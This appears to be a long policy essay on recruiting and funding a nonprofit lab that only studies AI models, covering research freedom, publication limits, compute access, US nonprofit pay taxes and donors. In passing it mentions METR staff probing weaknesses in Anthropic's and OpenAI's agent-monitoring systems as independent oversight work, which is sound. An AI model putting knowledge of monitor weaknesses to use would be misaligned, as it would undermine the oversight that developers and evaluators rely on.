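Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if it gets through ten stages. After the first stage, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the rest, so success in that stage is worth about $10 million. A university scientist costs $100,000 a year and a company scientist $200,000. Suppose scientists who are free to choose take the practical route half the time, and that route works 1% of the time. At the first stage, a company that directs the scientist's work gains $50,000 on average but pays an extra $100,000 in salary, so the research belongs at a university. At the last stage, the gain is $50 million, which is far more than the extra salary.

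By this reasoning, frontier labs will direct their researchers closely, because a small improvement in the next model can be worth a great deal. They will also neglect some basic questions. A project five stages from any payoff may be worthwhile at university pay but not at company pay, so a company will assign everyone to the project two stages away. A study-only lab could take up the neglected questions, and if researchers accept less pay for freedom, it could assign more people to them.

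Researchers also have to believe the promise of freedom. Aghion and colleagues suspect that universities can make this promise credibly because they are nonprofits. A company's chief executive may earn more when the share price rises and so has a good reason to interfere with research, while a university administrator gains little by telling professors what to study. A nonprofit lab would have the same advantage as a university, unless its donors wanted results quickly.

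### Secrecy and hiring in AI

The estimates above come from biologists and scientists in general. AI researchers used to have a reputation for valuing openness highly, and Apple's secrecy became a well-known recruiting problem. 9to5Mac (2015) reported academics' complaints that Apple's researchers shared nothing with the rest of the field. Yoshua Bengio said the strongest people "don't want to go into a closed environment where it's all secret."

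A year later Apple gave in, and its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at the field's main conference that the company would start publishing, partly to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Apple could have offered more money instead, but it evidently thought that higher pay alone wouldn't be enough or would cost more than publishing.

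Frontier labs have since become more secretive and have still hired many of the best researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved from universities to industry published far fewer papers afterward. They may still have cared about publishing but accepted the loss because the pay and computing power were so much better. Apple's pay and computing power in 2015 were not as far ahead of what other employers offered.

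Freedom to choose one's research can even be a reason to join a frontier lab, because a professor who is free to study anything may not be able to afford the experiments. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers writes that the cost of building large models was pushing academics to build on other people's. He wanted to work on the models themselves, and thought the opportunity to do this at a university was "closing fast."

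### What do frontier labs let researchers publish?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its training data and most details of how the company built it. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The same year, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had been one of the more open companies, had added layers of review and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. The company replied that its policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team amid concerns that the company was reluctant to publish bad news about AI's effect on the economy. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic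 research.

These restrictions affect some researchers more than others. Labs have a strong reason to hold back papers on how to train better models, because they could help competitors. Papers on how models work internally are less of a threat and can improve a lab's reputation. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, publishes regularly. A study-only lab would want to hire interpretability researchers, but they would gain less freedom to publish by moving than almost anyone else at a frontier lab.

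Researchers who accept less pay might gain more freedom to choose their projects. Frontier labs can reassign staff when priorities change, as Google did with most of AlphaFold's original authors. A company can also keep publishing a team's papers while moving its members to more product-focused work.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, has been urging academics to publish their work openly instead of joining large technology companies, according to Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*.

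Others stay outside the labs because they think the public needs independent experts, a motive closer to a mission than to a wish to publish. Bharat Chandar, of Stanford, and Frazier describe friends and colleagues leaving for the labs, and call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower." They argue that as labs draw professors and students away, society risks losing the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build. They also acknowledge that outsiders miss the chance to work with OpenAI's internal models, which are months ahead of anything the public can use.

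### Could a study-only lab offer full freedom?

A study-only lab couldn't let its researchers publish everything. If it released a model's weights, anyone could use the model, and the lab's promise never to deploy it would be meaningless. Publishing detailed instructions for training the model would have much the same effect, though more slowly. Ai2 can let its staff publish almost everything because it wants people to use its models.

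It is harder to decide whether to publish methods for understanding models. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that findings about dangerous abilities can inspire other researchers to build them. The post is about safety work inside frontier labs, but a study-only lab would spread the same knowledge by publishing it. But if it published none of its methods, nobody else could use them to find faults in the models people rely on.

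The findings themselves could be dangerous too. A model might have learned a rule of grammar or a way to make a virus spread more easily, and the lab often wouldn't know which until someone had done the research. So it couldn't honestly promise new recruits that they could publish their results, although the risk would be small in most areas of research.

Secrecy would also make the lab's published work harder to trust. Chesterman and Loy argue that academic authority depends on practices such as peer review and open methods, and that universities are finding it harder to reproduce or challenge claims about proprietary models. A nonprofit that kept its models private would cause the same difficulty. It could let outside scientists repeat experiments on its own computers, but it would have to vet the scientists and restrict what they took away.

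The lab could still offer better terms than a frontier lab. It has no product to protect, so it would have no commercial reason to hold back a paper. It could list the forbidden subjects in the employment contract, give reviewers a month to object to a paper, and let an outside panel settle disputes. Fixed deadlines are already customary in computer security. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

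Researchers also want credit for being first, and a lab can protect that credit even when it delays a paper. In 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent *Physical Review* papers with their evidence for the discovery of plutonium, but voluntarily delayed publication until after the war. The journal printed the papers in 1946 with the dates it had received them. A study-only lab could keep similar dated records, and tell a researcher's future employers that she had done important work it couldn't describe. This would help less if the findings had to stay secret for decades.

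The extra freedom to publish may be worth much less than the pay gap. Stern's 25% implies that being able to publish everything is worth $268,000 a year to the researcher in the earlier example. If a study-only lab let her publish 90% of her work and a frontier lab let her publish 60%, the difference would be worth about $80,000, or 13% of the pay gap. If the frontier lab let her publish only 10%, the difference would be worth about $214,000, or 35% of the gap. These figures are based on valuing every paper equally, but the papers the lab blocks might be her most important.

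Freedom to choose projects would have limits as well. Training a large model takes a team of engineers working on the same thing, and tracing what it has learned may involve a lot of routine inspection. If everyone followed their own interests, the dull work might not get done. The lab could hire some people for set tasks at higher pay and let others choose their projects at lower pay, much as in Aghion and colleagues' model, or it could give everyone a day or two a week for their own research.

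A study-only lab could also offer guaranteed funding, so that researchers wouldn't have to apply for grants. In survey experiments, *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) found that researchers vary considerably in how much they would pay for guaranteed funding and for more free time. Those with higher hourly pay would give up more money for time. This offer would appeal most to professors, who spend much of their time on grants and teaching. Researchers at frontier labs usually don't have to do either, so the lab would have to offer them something else.

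## Can access to large models make up for lower pay?

Access to large models can help a lab that only studies models recruit from universities, where most researchers can run only small experiments. It helps much less in recruiting from frontier labs, whose researchers already have better models and far more computers. To attract them, the lab would have to give each researcher more computing power than they have now, or more time to study one model. No study seems to have measured how much pay researchers would give up for either.

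### Four kinds of access

In 2026 anyone with a credit card can use most of the models that frontier labs sell, usually by sending text and getting text back. A researcher with this access can measure how a model behaves, but she can't see the internal activity behind its answers, and the company may withdraw the model before she finishes her study.

With the weights, she can run the model on her own computers, record each neuron's activity, alter it and see how the answers change. Interpretability research depends on this. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says even repeating someone else's test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Frontier labs keep the weights of their best models secret, but other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs as open-weight models.

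The weights are of little use without computing power. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so a researcher needs two just to load the model. To find out how training produced an ability, she may have to train many versions on different data, which takes far more computing power.

Frontier labs also use new models internally before releasing them, so their staff can study abilities that outsiders won't see for months.

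| | University researcher | Outside evaluator such as METR | Frontier lab researcher | Study-only lab researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Yes, usually at list price | Yes, sometimes free | Yes, with a large budget | Yes, usually at list price |
| Weights | Open-weight models | Open-weight models | Her employer's models, if her job requires it | The lab's own and open-weight models |
| Computing power | Often a few chips | Modest | A share of a very large supply | Whatever funders will buy |
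| Unreleased models | Rarely | Several companies' models, for limited periods | Her employer's | The lab's own |

### How short of computing power are universities?

The best-known survey found less of a shortage of computing power than many people expected. For *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 US researchers, who worried more about finding skilled people than about computing power. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, used a slightly larger sample from the same survey and found few differences between universities and companies. The main exceptions were heavy users of computing power, who wanted more.

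Researchers gave computing power more importance in other answers. When they explained why they had revised their projects, more than three-quarters mentioned trouble getting enough of it, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Fifty-nine percent called it the main cause of the previous decade's progress, but only 40% expected it to be the main cause in the next.

These answers are dated because CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* ran in June and July of that year, several months before ChatGPT's release. At the time, many AI researchers worked on models that fit on a single chip. The heavy users who wanted more compute are probably a better guide to the people a study-only lab needs.

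Two later studies found a clearer gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing power, especially on large general-purpose models, and that academics were increasingly building on models that companies had trained. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five.

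Khandelwal and colleagues also found that academics could do more with their chips than they might think. Pythia-1B's developers trained the billion-parameter language model on 64 chips in three days. With four newer chips and more efficient settings, the same training would take 18 days. But a frontier model is hundreds of times larger, and efficient settings can't make up for that difference.

Governments have tried to help by providing public computing. CSET estimated that the first six computing resources in the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of a somewhat newer type, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. By comparison, the frontier lab xAI had around 200,000 chips at one site in 2025. Public machines also serve many projects, including ones in physics and climate science. If 400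 teams shared the American pilot equally, each would get the equivalent of about 12 H100s.

A study-only lab could offer much more than that. At $2.50 an hour, an H100 costs about $22,000 a year to rent, so the $620,000 pay gap in the earlier example would cover 28 of them. Unlike a raise, this spending also produces research. For a professor who might otherwise leave for a frontier lab's computing power, 28 chips of her own could matter more than another $100,000 in salary, though they would not impress someone who already works at a frontier lab.

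### AI tools as a working condition

Researchers now also need computing power for AI agents that write code and run experiments for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, which is more than the top of METR's salary range for research staff and about 12 times the roughly $50,000 that Epoch AI estimates a postdoc earns.

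The median figure was $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, and more than $600 by mid-August, Fortune (2026) reported. For the heaviest users, the figure is now as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

OpenAI's cost is presumably well below these prices, since it runs its own models. An outside lab usually has to pay the list price or find a company willing to donate access. If METR's 35 staff each used $2,400 a day at list prices, the bill would be $21 million a year, compared with the payroll of about $14 million estimated earlier. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it might be able to pay this for a while, but a typical university department could not.

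Mink, who writes for the newsletter The Rundown AI, argues that frontier labs also gain from getting new models early, because staff have time to work out how to use them. He adds that the size of the advantage is hard to measure.

But more spending doesn't produce proportionally more research. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Anthropic's staff have trouble keeping up with what their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

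A study-only lab may therefore not have to match the whole $600,000. If the first $200 a day gives a researcher most of the benefit, the lab could provide that for $50,000 a year. But a researcher used to running many agents at once may feel that a tight budget makes her slower and her work duller.

Some people might prefer the slower job. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees turning to "meta-work," such as building tools to keep track of their agents. A researcher who enjoys tracing circuits herself might not want to spend her day supervising software that does it. But a lab that relied on such preferences would get less done.

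### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR offers access to internal models from several frontier labs, while an OpenAI employee would normally see only OpenAI's. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, which companies often hide from customers.

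METR has also placed people inside companies. One employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gives six METR employees company laptops, desks, internal tools and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether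 it thinks a redaction was justified.

An assessment METR published in November shows the kind of access its researchers can get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from mid-August, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*). The data covered training methods, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The staff still didn't have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

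METR was free to publish its main conclusions, even when it disagreed with Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

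METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion.

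A researcher at METR can learn things that almost nobody outside a frontier lab knows, but she may not be able to publish the most interesting ones. Her access also depends on the lab's goodwill. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

When a researcher works inside a lab, the lab also gets a chance to recruit her. One member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed their work. Every placement introduces a few METR staff to an employer that pays in stock.

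METR was already examining four companies' internal models by February, but its growth was still slow up to August 2026, which suggests that unusual access hasn't solved its hiring problem. The October arrangement is too recent to judge. More employers may soon offer similar arrangements, since Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators inside labs.

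### What could a frontier lab researcher gain?

A study-only lab wouldn't need anyone's permission to study its own model. Its researchers could examine every part of it, including the training data and copies saved during training. Many frontier lab researchers can already do this with better models, so a study-only lab would have to offer them something more.

A study-only lab might make up for lower pay by giving each researcher more chips. A frontier lab has more chips in total, but it needs most of them to serve customers and build its next model. If a frontier lab with 200,000 chips gave 4,000 to an interpretability team of 50 people, each would have 80. A study-only lab with 6,000 chips and 40 researchers could offer each of them 150.

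However, the study-only lab also has to train the model. If training occupies all its chips for half of every year, the average falls to 75 chips per researcher, slightly below the frontier lab's. If it trains for six months and then studies the model for 18, the average is about 113. The lab can give its researchers more computing power than a frontier lab, but only if it trains new models less often.

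That schedule would also give them more time with each model. Frontier labs release new models every few months, and a team studying one closely may have to start on another before it finishes. In 18 months, 40 researchers could spend 60 person-years studying a single model. This would appeal to researchers who have had to abandon promising projects because their employers moved on.

The model would also become outdated, as frontier labs would probably have released several better ones by the end of the 18 months. This matters little to a researcher studying how a network represents grammar, but a lot to one studying dangerous abilities that only the newest models have. The lab should therefore expect more success recruiting for basic science than for work on the latest risks.

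A frontier lab could easily match the offer if it wanted to keep someone. In the example, giving each member of its interpretability team 150 chips would take another 3,500 chips, less than 2% of its total. A study-only lab can count on its advantage in computing power only if frontier labs think those chips are worth more elsewhere. Frontier labs would find it harder to match extra study time, because they have to keep releasing new models to stay in business.

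Security rules would make the job somewhat less appealing. A lab that promises never to release its weights has to protect them from theft, which might mean separate computers, controlled rooms and little remote work. Researchers at frontier labs work under similar rules, but most university researchers don't.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can get much of what a study-only lab offers by downloading an open-weight model. The best ones are only months behind the frontier. If a study-only lab took two years to raise money, hire a team and train its first model, that model might be worse than one anyone could study for free.

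Publicly released model weights help universities most. A professor who once had to join a company to examine a large model can now do so on rented chips, so she has less reason to leave for a frontier lab or a lab that only studies models. If she has enough chips for the work, she can also publish everything she finds, because the weights are already public.

But most open-weight models come without their training data or copies from earlier in training. A researcher who finds that such a model can plan several steps ahead can look for the part of the network responsible, but she can't see when the ability developed or retrain the model without some of the data to find out what caused it. Ai2 publishes the data and earlier copies, but for much smaller models than the best open-weight ones. A study-only lab could offer a large model's complete training history and enough computing power to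 repeat parts of the training, which very few researchers can get outside frontier labs.

The lab could also start with open-weight models, as LawZero plans to do. If its researchers could answer most of their questions using those models, it might never need to train its own.

### Could automation shrink the team?

AI agents might help more by reducing how many people the lab has to recruit. They do best on work that a computer can check, which includes part of interpretability. If a researcher thinks a group of neurons handles negation, an agent can switch the neurons off in thousands of sentences and measure what happens. It is harder to check which explanations are interesting.

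Agents are still weak at this kind of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

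Suppose a study-only lab would need 170 researchers without agents, and 60% of their work is routine. If agents take over the routine work, and directing and checking them takes people a fifth of the time that work used to take, the lab needs 52% as many people, or about 88. Even if the agents needed no direction or checking, the lab would still need 68 people for the other 40% of the work.

In the earlier example, about 93 qualified researchers would accept a salary of $450,000, which is just about enough for the smaller team. To attract 170, the lab would have to pay about $527,000. The table compares the costs, assuming AI use at OpenAI's median rate.

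| | 170 people without agents | 88 people with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $90 million | $40 million |
| AI use | none | $53 million |
| Total | $90 million | $93 million |

The lab saves no money in this case, but it has to persuade only half as many people to join. It could spend less by running open-weight agents on its own chips, which would also keep its findings private. Using a frontier lab's agents would send those findings to a company that competes with it for staff. Using its own model as an agent would be cheap, but it would undermine the safety argument for microscope AI, which depends on keeping the model from acting in the world.

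Automation could shrink a study-only lab's team, but the remaining jobs would be harder to fill, and the pay gap for each member could widen. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. A study-only lab would want the same qualities, and the people known to have them tend to be experienced researchers with the most unvested stock.

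Junior positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as agents take on more work. If other frontier labs do the same, some very able graduates will get no offers from any of them. A study-only lab could hire these graduates, give them more computing power than a university would, and let them develop judgment by working closely with one model. After two or three years, though, frontier labs would probably want to hire them.

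## What can be paid instead of equity, and who would fund it?

Cash is the simplest substitute for equity. A lab with 100 technical staff could match the frontier lab's offer in the earlier example for about $108 million a year. Retention bonuses can help it keep people. Prizes, royalties and stock in a subsidiary are less dependable. If the lab trains frontier models, computers will cost it far more than staff. Many of the donors who could pay for this got rich from frontier labs, which is a problem for any organization that assesses those labs.

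### Higher salaries

The researcher in the earlier example values a dollar of stock at 60 cents in cash, so a lab offer of $1.55 million a year is worth $1.07 million to her. If she also values the nonprofit's other attractions at $200,000 a year, a salary of $870,000 is enough to match the lab's offer.

Cash is harder for the employer to provide than equity, because a nonprofit has to raise the whole salary from donors every year. Salaries also do little to stop people leaving, because a researcher who quits keeps everything she has earned.

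### US limits on nonprofit pay

Section 4958 of the US tax code penalizes charity insiders who receive more than reasonable pay. An insider is anyone who has had substantial influence over the charity in the past five years, such as a director, a chief executive or sometimes a scientist who runs a large part of it. The insider has to return the excess and pay a tax of 25% of it, plus another 200% if she doesn't return it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe tax too.

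Reasonable pay is what similar organizations, including companies, would ordinarily pay for similar work. A board can protect itself by having members without a conflict of interest approve the pay in advance, using data on comparable jobs, and by recording its reasons. A lab could therefore defend a salary of $1.07 million, or even $2 million, by pointing to pay at frontier labs. The comparison would be hard to document because those labs rarely publish their offers and the board would have to estimate the value of the stock in them.

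Most researchers aren't insiders, and the rule doesn't cover fixed pay in a person's first contract if they had no influence over the charity before signing it. But a charity that overpays anyone badly enough can lose its tax exemption.

Section 4960 makes the employer pay a 21% tax on any pay above $1 million a year, even if that pay is reasonable. A nonprofit that pays a $3 million salary would owe 21% of $2 million, or $420,000, on top of the salary.

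Until recently, the tax applied only to a nonprofit's five best-paid employees and to anyone who had been in that group in an earlier year (Arnold & Porter, *IRS Announces Interpretation of the Expanded Group of Nonprofit Employees*, 2026). The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended it to every employee for tax years beginning after December 31, 2025. A lab that pays 100 researchers $2 million each would have owed about $1.05 million under the old rule and now owes $21 million.

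The tax is still small compared with the pay gap. At $1.07 million a year, it adds only $14,700 per person. METR could raise its highest advertised salary by more than $400,000 and stay below the tax threshold.

### Bonuses for staying

A retention bonus is the closest cash equivalent of vesting. The employer promises employees a sum that they receive only if they stay until a certain date.

The timing of a bonus affects the tax, because a bonus generally counts as pay in the year when the employee no longer has to stay to receive it. Dorado (2026), in *Expanded Section 4960 Rules Create New Financial Planning Challenges for Nonprofits*, warns that spikes in pay can trigger the tax for people with base salaries well below $1 million. A researcher with a salary of $450,000 and a $1 million bonus after four years would receive $1.45 million in the last year, and the nonprofit would owe $94,500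 in tax. If the nonprofit instead paid $500,000 after two years and $500,000 after four, she would never receive more than $950,000 in a year, and the nonprofit would owe no tax.

Shorter intervals also make the bonus less effective at keeping people. Someone thinking of leaving after 18 months will probably wait six months for $500,000, but may not wait another two and a half years for $1 million. Employees with stock options tend to quit soon after a vesting date, and employees with bonuses would probably do the same after a payment. A lab should therefore avoid giving a whole team the same bonus date.

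A fixed bonus doesn't grow the way stock can. If a frontier lab's shares triple, its researchers become much harder to hire away, but a $500,000 bonus is still worth $500,000. The nonprofit could link bonuses to a broad stock index to keep up with some of the growth. Linking them to AI companies' share prices would keep up better, but would give its staff a stake in the success of frontier labs.

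Staff also need to trust that they will be paid. A lab that promises 100 people $1 million each owes them $100 million, and it should have that money in the bank before recruiting. A researcher who suspects that the main donor might lose interest will discount the bonus much as she discounts stock.

### Prizes and royalties

Prizes appeal to donors because they cost money only when someone succeeds, but they appeal less to staff. A lab with 100 researchers could give five of them $3 million each every year, the size of a Breakthrough Prize, one of the largest awards in science. That averages $150,000 a year per researcher, but anyone with debts or a young family would probably prefer a raise of that amount.

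The raise is also cheaper because it wouldn't bring anyone's pay up to the tax threshold. Both plans cost $15 million a year before this tax, but each prize winner with a salary of $450,000 would be $2.45 million over the threshold, so the prizes would add about $2.6 million in tax.

Prizes can also discourage people from helping each other. Much of the lab's work would be shared, so it would be hard to say whose part led to a discovery. Prizes work better for people outside the lab, who can keep their university jobs while they attempt a well-defined problem. But they would have to come to the lab to work on its private models.

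Universities often give inventors about a third of patent income, and a study-only lab could do the same if it learned something commercially useful from its models. The lab would need $186 million a year in licensing income to pay each of 100 researchers $620,000 a year from a one-third share. A few discoveries earn that much. Northwestern University sold part of its royalty rights to the drug Lyrica for $700 million in 2007. But most patents earn little, and a recruit can't know whether hers will be an exception. Paying staff this way would also give them a reason to choose patentable questions over more important ones.

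### Stock in a subsidiary

A nonprofit can own a company, and that company can issue stock. A study-only lab might set up such a company to sell software for inspecting other developers' models, and give the lab's researchers shares in the company.

Giving 100 people $620,000 of stock a year for four years takes $248 million of stock. If staff receive 20% of the shares, the business needs to be worth $1.24 billion, and more if it also has to attract investors. Most software companies never reach that value.

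The lab could bar its subsidiary from using the models the lab had promised not to deploy, but staff would then have a financial reason to want the rule changed, as they would if they held shares in the lab itself.

Paying through a subsidiary doesn't avoid the 21% tax either, because the law adds together what a nonprofit and its related organizations pay the same person, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). If a researcher receives $450,000 from the nonprofit and $1.2 million in vesting stock from its subsidiary, the total is $1.65 million and the tax is $136,500.

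Moving her entirely to the subsidiary wouldn't help. The IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026) confirms that once the tax covers an employee, it covers her permanently. Someone who has only ever worked for the subsidiary isn't covered, and the IRS plans to keep an exception for company employees who do a limited amount of work for the related nonprofit. So a lab that wants to offer stock should decide which organization will employ people before it hires them.

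### Hiring people who are already rich

Some researchers no longer need a high salary. By one estimate, up to 2,800 Anthropic employees held more than $10 million of stock at the listing. If 1% of them joined a study-only lab each year and stayed for two years, the lab would have 56 of them at a time. If it paid them $100,000 each and paid 44 other people $1.07 million each, its payroll would be about $53 million, half of what it would cost to pay all 100 the higher salary.

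Even 1% may be too high, because such moves have been rare so far and many of those 2,800 don't have the skills the lab needs. Others will still be waiting for stock to vest.

Paying colleagues such different salaries for similar work could also cause resentment, although wealthy staff might not mind. A more serious problem is that wealthy staff can leave whenever they get bored. A lab could have them start new projects and train younger researchers, and rely on people with retention bonuses for work that takes many years.

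Former frontier lab employees may also still own stock in their old company. That rules them out from auditing it, but matters less if they join a lab that studies only its own models.

### What would 100 technical staff cost?

The table shows the annual cost of 100 technical staff at three levels of pay. The lowest is the nonprofit salary from the earlier example, the middle matches the frontier lab's offer after discounts, and the highest might attract people with better offers. The last two columns show pay, including the excise tax, as a share of the lab's total budget. Both budgets include an assumed $10 million a year for offices and ordinary computing, and the last also includes a frontier training run every two years.

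| Pay per person | Salaries | Excise tax | Total | Share of budget with no training | Share with frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | $45 million | none | $45 million | 82% | 5% |
| $1.07 million | $107 million | $1.5 million | $108.5 million | 92% | 11% |
| $2 million | $200 million | $21 million | $221 million | 96% | 20% |

These figures leave out benefits, payroll taxes and support staff.

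Frontier labs don't publish what a training run costs, but it can be roughly estimated. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically achieves about 40% of that in training, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The largest runs of 2025 used roughly 3 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken 210 million to 350 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $530 million to $880 million.

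Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. One more year of growth at that rate gives $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion for the largest run of 2026. The table uses $1.7 billion, or $850 million a year for a lab that does one such run every two years. A lab that owns its chips or trains with less precise arithmetic might pay much less. These figures cover only the final run, and the experiments before it can cost more.

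Raising pay from $450,000 to $1.07 million would increase the whole budget of a lab that trains frontier models by about 7%, but it would more than double the budget of a nonprofit that trains nothing. A funder willing to spend $850 million a year on computing would be foolish to hire a weaker team to save $63 million. METR and similar organizations therefore have more reason to worry about salaries than a study-only lab that works at the frontier, even though the lab would need much more money overall.

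A study-only lab doesn't have to work at the frontier. Estimated the same way, training a model as large as Apertus would cost only about $11 million, so pay would still be most of the budget. AI agents could change this, because 100 staff who used them as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would cost $60 million a year in agent use, more than the salaries at the lowest pay level.

Pay is a larger share of costs at real frontier labs than the table suggests, because they employ thousands of people. OpenAI's stock-based compensation alone was about 18% of its $34 billion of spending in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the development costs of four well-known models released between 2020 and 2023, when training runs were far cheaper.

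Computing has since become the larger commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about $150 million per employee, more than three times the average value of an employee's equity at the listing.

### Donations from lab stock

Staff costs of $108.5 million a year would require an endowment of about $2.7 billion if the lab spent 4% of it each year. A frontier training run every two years and the other costs would raise that to about $24 billion. Few donors have had that much to give, but Anthropic's listing has created several more who do.

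The largest commitment comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Endowing the 100 salaries permanently would take 2.4% of that. However, the founders can withdraw the pledge, and its value depends on Anthropic's share price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

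Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of equity with more of its stock. Early employees could have each donated share matched with three more, so a $1 million gift could bring a charity $4 million. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that, according to the company, about half its employees take part. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, which Weinberg describes as a large non-cash expense in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

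In October 2026 Anthropic announced a third source, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion.

A study-only lab shouldn't count on this fund, which is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and not an independent charity. Anthropic says it might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, and its main example is helping workers harmed by AI. It also says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value. A study-only lab would do much the same research.

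Little of this money is available yet. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Smaller batches become available before then, including on January 5, January 19 and February 2. The largest batch, about 1.7 billion shares, comes after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, according to MarketWatch. That is slightly more than all the earlier batches together. A nonprofit that hires people now because it expects these gifts is betting on what the shares will be worth in the spring.

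Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in a blog post that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount donors intend to give. Many causes are competing for that money, including global health and animal welfare. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," although he expects AI donors to act with more urgency.

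A founder of Anthropic has a particular reason to hesitate before donating to a study-only lab, because the lab would spend much of the gift hiring the kind of researchers Anthropic employs. An ordinary Anthropic employee has less to lose from this and may even want to work at the lab.

Other large funders have ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, but at OpenAI's August 2026 valuation it would be worth about $220 billion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014. Its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times.

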